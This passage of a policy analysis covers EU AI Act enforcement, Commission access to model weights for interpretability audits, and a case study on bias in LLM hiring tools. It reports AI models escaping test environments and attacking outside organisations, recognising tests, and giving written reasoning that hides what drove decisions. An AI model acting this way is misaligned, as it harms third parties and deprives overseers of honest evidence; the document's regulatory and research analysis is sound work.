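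The Commission must state the purpose of the evaluation in its request, and the access must still suit that purpose. The Commission could hardly justify demanding a model's weights to check a company's summary of its training data. The demand would be much easier to justify if the model recognised most of its tests and the Commission wanted to know whether it would misbehave when it did not recognise that it was being tested.

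The Commission would need tools as well as the weights to interpret a model. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment also required a trained autoencoder and an earlier version of the model. Employee-level access probably includes tools that a company already has, but the regulation does not clearly oblige a company to build tools it lacks, and it is uncertain whether the Commission could demand earlier versions of a model. If a company had no interpretability team, the Commission's experts would have to build the tools themselves.

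Finding those experts may also be difficult, because few people outside the developers can analyse a frontier model's activations, and many of those people have worked with a developer. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, personnel and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous twelve months. The regulation does not automatically exclude people with such ties. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of independent advisers, without an open call.

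The Commission can require a company to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to its model. This would help limit evaluation awareness, because a company that logged the Commission's prompts could train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model might then recognise the tests.

These powers go much further than the Code, because the Commission rather than the company chooses the evaluation, and Meta has to cooperate as much as any signatory.

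### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The question about outside evaluators is the closest to the Code's provision on activations, but Virkkunen mentioned only the level of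 access. If the request is no more specific than that, a company could answer it by describing an API.

Attention then shifted to two incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could even recall models.

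dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarised that article as saying that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. That judgement alone does not permit a compliance evaluation under Article 92, which requires the information gathered under Article 91 to be insufficient. The Commission would therefore first have to find the replies to its formal requests insufficient, unless it investigated systemic risk instead of compliance.

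According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

This is the closest any publicly known request from the AI Office has come to interpretability. It probably refers at least partly to chains of thought that people can no longer easily read or rely on, a development the Code says companies should report. A company that admitted its models had this problem would have to explain what it monitors instead, and activations are an obvious candidate. But the Commission asked only for information about the problem, and has not told anyone to solve it by looking inside the model.

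Examining a model's activations could help investigators. Claude Mythos 5, for example, often concluded on poor grounds that the targets of its attacks were simulated. Investigators would want to know whether its activations also represented the targets as simulated, or whether its written reasoning was an excuse. Transcripts alone cannot answer this question, and present white-box methods might not either.

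The Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so as of 6 December 2026 it had not opened proceedings or asked for access to either company's models over these incidents.

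Any case would involve a dispute over the Act's research exemption, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The outcome could also affect white-box work, most of which developers do before release. The Commission's position is strongest for models that a company later sells in the EU, because Article 55 requires an assessment of those models, much of it before the sale. The exemption is a more serious obstacle for a model that never leaves the laboratory.

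### Guidance and capacity

The Commission's guidance on the Code has so far dealt with other subjects. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The report separates risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and provides a checklist. It could help an official find out who decided not to examine a model's activations, but it does not address whether that decision was acceptable.

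A workshop planned for January 2027 is more promising. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to discuss *embedded evaluations*, in which outside evaluators work with a developer for an extended period and have access similar to an employee's. The call asks what access would be suitable and gives examples, including unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. It does not mention activations or interpretability, but employee-like access could easily include both. The workshop is meant to establish the state of the art in such evaluations. If the AI Office adopted a standard that let embedded evaluators study activations, companies would find it harder to argue that reading outputs is enough.

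The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could in principle develop a shared view of when evaluators need white-box access, but the signatories have a common interest in keeping that view undemanding.

It is doubtful that the AI Office could carry out a white-box evaluation itself. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, many of whom worked on research funding and other parts of AI policy. That July it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered risks, including loss of control and cyber offence, and the sixth covered an interface for testing agents. No lot was devoted to interpretability, although a contractor could use it to study loss of control. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.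 The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower could reveal that a company's own researchers had found something worrying in a model's activations and that the Model Report omitted it.

The scientific panel now has a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The same month, three campaign groups complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about evaluation results. The complaint is fair, especially for white-box results. An official can rerun a benchmark through an API, but checking whether suppressing a direction changed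 a model's behaviour requires the weights, the direction and someone who knows how to use them.

### What signatories do with model internals

Full Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders have to judge companies by their safety frameworks, system cards and research papers. The published work of three large signatories differs widely.

Anthropic uses internal evidence mainly to study misalignment, which falls under loss of control in the Code. It audited Sonnet 4.5 for a technical reason, the model's frequent remarks about being tested.

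OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It classes other abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests, separately as research topics. OpenAI looked for deception in GPT-5's chain of thought, and it found the "misaligned persona" feature while researching why training a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave more widely.

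Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 addresses models that might deceive their developers. Its proposed first defence is an automated monitor that reads the model's explicit reasoning. The company acknowledges that this may no longer be enough once a model can reason in ways people cannot monitor, and leaves the solution to further research. Its Gemini probes read activations, but their purpose is to detect misuse by users.

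xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, took a simpler approach in its risk framework of August 2025. For loss of control it relied on a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, and it accepted a rate of dishonesty below one half. That is a generous limit, and checking it requires nothing but the model's answers.

### What the Code caused

All three of the larger companies had begun interpretability work before the Code existed in its final form.

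| Company | Before 10 July 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Teams search for a planted hidden objective (March 2025) | White-box audit of Sonnet 4.5 before release (September 2025); larger audits in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Autoencoder finds a "misaligned persona" feature (June 2025) | Chain-of-thought monitoring of GPT-5 for deception (August 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Work on autoencoders scaled back (March 2025) | Probes against misuse of Gemini (January 2026) |

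Anthropic's move from experiments to an audit before release is the change most likely to have resulted from the Code, because it came only two months after the Code was published. But the March experiment was already practice for such audits, and in April 2025 Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most model problems with interpretability by 2027. The Commission could not enforce Article 55 until August 2026, so a company that wanted only to satisfy the regulator had little reason to hurry.

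Comparing dates alone may understate the Code's influence, because companies could read the drafts long before July 2025. The second draft mentioned white-box access in December 2024, three months before Anthropic published its auditing experiment. If the drafts had been an important cause of such work, other companies would probably have moved in the same direction, but Google DeepMind scaled back its autoencoder work in the month the third draft appeared.

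The differences after July 2025 are stronger evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the same chapter, but only Anthropic regularly included white-box audits for misalignment in its published assessments. The companies' research interests and opinions of the methods explain that difference better than the chapter does.

The Code may have had effects that would not show up in system cards and that nobody outside the AI Office can see. A company could have given its evaluators access to activations for the first time in 2026 and described this only in a confidential Model Report. The reporting duty might also discourage a company from abandoning white-box work, because the AI Office could compare the new report with the previous one and ask what had changed.

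The new rules have more clearly changed what companies tell the regulator. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. Signatories also now send their Model Reports to the AI Office. Before August 2025, developers decided whether to share such information with European officials.

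## A language model that screens job applicants: where both sets of duties apply

Suppose a retailer gets 4,000 applications for 60 jobs and buys a tool that reads each application and recommends whom to interview. The firm that sells the tool sends every application, with instructions, to a large language model that another company runs, and has not trained a model itself. The tool advises against interviewing one applicant, a recruiter agrees, and the applicant asks why.

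Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the tool is a high-risk system. It runs on a general-purpose model, which may also pose systemic risk. The rules on explaining decisions and the rules on the most capable models can therefore both apply to a single recommendation about an applicant, although they bind different companies.

### Who owes what to whom

| Who | Duty | Recipient |
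|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a)) | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Model's developer | Information about the model (Article 53(1)(b)) | Tool's provider |
| Model's developer | Evaluation and mitigation, if the model poses systemic risk (Article 55) | None named |
| Tool's provider | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Authorities |
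| Tool's provider | Instructions, and a design that staff can interpret and oversee (Articles 13 and 14) | Employer |
| Employer | Notice that it uses a high-risk system (Article 26) | Applicants |
| Employer | Explanation of the decision (Article 86, and the GDPR if the decision is automated enough) | Applicant who asks |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer only to tell applicants that they are subject to the system. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* advises employers to mention the right to an explanation as well, which is sensible because few applicants will have heard of it.

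Article 26 also requires the retailer to monitor the tool. If the retailer has reason to consider that the tool endangers fundamental rights, for instance because it favours one sex, it must alert the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool. This protects applicants, but it also gives a busy employer a reason not to monitor the tool closely.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, an employer becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its purpose. A personnel manager who sets up a general chatbot to sort applications could therefore make the retailer responsible for all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified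 that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it might be able to do with a sentence in the terms of use.

### What the developer tells the tool's provider

Articles 11, 13, 14, 25 and 26 will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027, but the duty of the model's developer to inform the tool's provider already applies. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information the developer must provide, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the means of integrating it into other software, and the type, origin and curation of its training data.

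If the retailer passed all of this on, the applicant might learn that a model with 400 billion parameters had processed her application, but not what counted against her. The list does not include tests for bias, findings about the model's internal representations, or an explanation of how the model handles a particular kind of decision.

But it is only a minimum, because the European Commission's *Article 53* also requires information that gives the tool's provider "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables the provider to meet its own duties. The Commission repeats that purpose in its FAQ. The provider's duties include building a tool whose output the retailer's staff can interpret. If the developer knows that the model's hiring recommendations change with the applicant's name, the provider needs to know about that limitation.

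A developer that never tested its model on recruitment has no results to share, and Article 53(1)(b) does not clearly oblige it to test for this one use among thousands. The duty to share documentation also does not override trade secret protection. The provider could run its own tests through the developer's API, which would help the applicant more than the documentation would.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. The tool's provider might receive no documentation, but it would have the model's parameters and could study the activations itself. This access is more useful than documentation for investigating bias.

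The Digital Omnibus on AI strengthened the provider's position by naming suppliers of AI models in Article 25(4). From December 2027, the model's developer and the tool's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. The agreement must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is a less demanding standard than the Code of Practice's reference to the forefront of research. A small firm will probably get bias statistics from the developer sooner than it gets access to the model's activations.

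### Hiring recommendations that change with a name

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, give the retailer a good reason to hesitate before sending the applicant the paragraph that preceded her rejection.

Researchers took 111 real résumés from information technology and varied the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate, and included one of four warnings against discrimination in every prompt. In this simple set-up, the warnings kept differences in interview rates between the groups close to zero.

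Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the prompt still included the warnings. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's culture description made little difference.

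The gaps were also hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's description and called for a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, and returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody. A provider that checked its tool with one prompt and then let each customer add a company profile would have learned little about how the tool behaved for those customers.

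Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the demographic signal changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned the signal in any of these cases.

The study's scenarios mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and it compared only two racial groups and two genders, using American names. A European retailer would want to know the effects of Turkish or Moroccan names, age, and disability.

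*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the behavioural finding, with smaller effects. It used the résumé data from Karvonen and Marks together with job descriptions. A language model proposed attributes that might sway a decision, and software added or removed each one and compared the results. Five of the seven models favoured Black candidates and five favoured women, by about 3 to 5 points, usually without citing the attribute as a reason. The researchers allowed the attribute to appear as a reason in up to 30% of the cases where changing it flipped the decision. One model also favoured Spanish speakers, which nobody had thought to test. In many other cases the reasoning did cite race or gender, whereas Karvonen and Marks found that it never did.

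*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name. The models answered yes or no without written reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of at most 3 points in favour of Black-sounding names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. These results are encouraging, but models in 2025 also passed this kind of test, which varies only the names in a fixed prompt, until Karvonen and Marks added a company profile.

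### The model's reasoning as the legal explanation

An example from Arcuschin and colleagues illustrates the legal difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications with identical finances, one of which included a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one application, saying that the debt was too high for the income, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Either explanation would have looked good to the applicant who received it.

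In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". An explanation that cites an applicant's debt when religion was the deciding factor does not meet that standard, however readable it is. Karvonen and Marks point out that a model screening résumés can easily produce respectable reasons for either decision.

Even so, the retailer should keep the reasoning as a source of claims to check. If it contains the claim that the applicant has no forklift licence, but her licence is on page two of her application, she can contest the mistake. The tool's provider can then add the licence to the top of the application and run the model again. The explanation the retailer sends should contain only claims that have been checked and found correct.

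A record of what the system did is a more reliable basis. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* recommends structured records of tool calls, memory access, intermediate decisions and what the system observed. It notes that attribution methods such as SHAP explain one prediction, while an agent's result may depend on a chain of earlier steps. Suppose the retailer's tool looks up applicants online. The record might show that it opened the profile of another woman with the same name, that the model then scored the application 4 out of 10, and that the recruiter confirmed the rejection eight seconds later. The retailer could use this record to explain the tool's role under Article 86 and correct the error.

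*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of a simulated model that preferred some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the model's recommendations up to 90% of the time. A recorded human approval is therefore weak evidence that a person exercised judgement. A recruiter's near-constant agreement with the tool may even help the applicant, because it brings the case closer to an automated decision under the GDPR.

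A complete record of a biased decision can still show no sign of bias. It would contain the right résumé, job description, score and approval, but nothing to show that the applicant's name affected the result. The record helps detect discrimination mainly because someone can use it later to repeat the decision with a different name. That requires the exact prompt and the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired by then. Article 26 requires employers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but neither it nor Annex XII guarantees that the old model will still be available.

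### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the four open models. They ran each model on invented scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender and compared the average activations. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, *u*, which they scaled to length one. They took *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, and moved every activation *v* to it:

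v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose *u* = (0.6, 0.8), and the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3 along it, so *b* = 2. An applicant's activation of (3, 1) lies at 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 along *u*. The edit subtracts 0.6 times *u* and gives (2.64, 0.52), which lies at 2. It moves every other applicant's activation to 2 as well, so this direction no longer distinguishes them. The edit doesn't change the part of an activation at right angles to *u*. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every token.

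The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, three of the models lost about 1 point or less, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan on smaller models roughly halved the bias but transferred poorly between prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues tested only outputs, so their studies support the finding of bias but do not test the method for reducing it.

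Anthropic's researchers performed the same kind of operation on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with directions that represented tests. Safety interpretability methods clearly have some use in addressing the concerns of anti-discrimination law.

Karvonen and Marks exposed the discrimination by changing applicants' names and counting interviews, which anyone with access to the tool could do. Their work on the model's internals reduced the bias and, in one experiment, helped to establish its cause. The study therefore does not prove that inspecting a model exposes discrimination that its stated reasons hide.

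In that experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also suggest prestige or region, but the edit, which had been derived from a separate data set, shrank this gap too, so the models were probably inferring race from the college. Under European equality law, an employer can rarely justify rejecting someone because of ethnic origin, but can sometimes justify a neutral criterion that happens to disadvantage one group. Evidence like this could help a court decide which of the two it is dealing with.

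### From a biased model to one rejection

None of this explains why the tool rejected a particular applicant. When Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, changing the name changed the answer in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or about 15%. Roughly 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one, so most cancelled out and the average gap was only 3 percentage points. A model that favours Black applicants on average could therefore still deny a Black applicant an interview because of her name. Conversely, most people whom a biased model rejects would have failed under any name.

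A single flip does not prove discrimination either. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models which retrieve and rank résumés can react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or gender. Anyone testing the applicant's file should therefore also try several names from her own demographic group. If those names flip the result just as often, the tool is erratic, which is a good reason to contest the decision, but a different reason from discrimination.

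An examiner with access to the activations could also rerun her application with the gender direction neutralised. This would catch clues that nobody thinks to change by hand, such as a women's football club or a gap in employment. If the decision changed, she could act on that result, though the examiner would need to run controls with random directions, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. Karvonen and Marks did not use their method to explain individual rejections, so its reliability for that purpose is unknown.

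The two aims therefore overlap more than the examples of the loan applicant and the safety team suggested, but the overlap is narrow. It covers cases in which an applicant suspects that a protected characteristic decided the outcome and ordinary tests cannot show whether it did. When the issue is a missing licence or too little experience, rerunning the model with that entry changed gives her a better answer with far less work.

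### Who could get at the evidence

The retailer sees the tool's recommendations, and the tool's provider sees whatever the developer's API returns. Only the developer has the model's activations, unless the model is open. Access alone would not be enough, because different readers need different explanations. Orgad and colleagues note that a policymaker needs a summary of a whole system, while a clinician needs reasons for a single case. Shared evidence would need at least two explanations, one for the authority and another for the applicant.

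Supervision is simplest if the model's developer also sells the recruitment tool. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office then supervises both the model and the system. It can order access to the system, require explanations of it, and appoint outside experts and auditors. One team of examiners could check whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test and whether the recruitment tool built on it treats women and men alike. The team would still have to keep the two legal bases separate, because the European Union limits the use of information collected under these powers to the purposes of the AI Act.

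The retailer's tool and the underlying model come from different firms, so a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. Under Article 77, equality bodies can obtain existing documentation through the national authority and, if that is insufficient, ask it to organise technical tests of the tool. An obvious test would compare the tool's results for paired résumés. If the authority found a gap and wanted to know its cause, it would need the cooperation of the model's developer, which it does not supervise. One retailer's rejections would also be a weak ground for the AI Office to evaluate the model under Article 92.

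The new Article 4a lets providers and employers process data on ethnic origin in exceptional cases to detect bias, but only if they cannot do so with other data, including synthetic data. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data, so the retailer could not send its applicants' ethnic origins to the developer for an analysis of the activations. Using fictitious applicants avoids this problem, and most of the research already does so.

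Paired tests need only a few thousand queries, so cost is a weak objection to them. Cost is a stronger objection to white-box work by a small firm, but much less of one for a developer that already audits its models for hidden aims, because it has the staff and software and would mainly need new sets of contrasting prompts. Trade secrets need not block the work either. An authority can see confidential material that the applicant cannot, as in CK's case, and the applicant needs only the finding that her result depended on the direction, not the direction itself.

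Security deserves more weight. Running the analysis on the developer's computers would keep the parameters there, but the examiner would have to trust that the developer ran her code on the model the retailer's tool uses. She could partly check this by submitting some of the same applications through the tool and comparing the recommendations.
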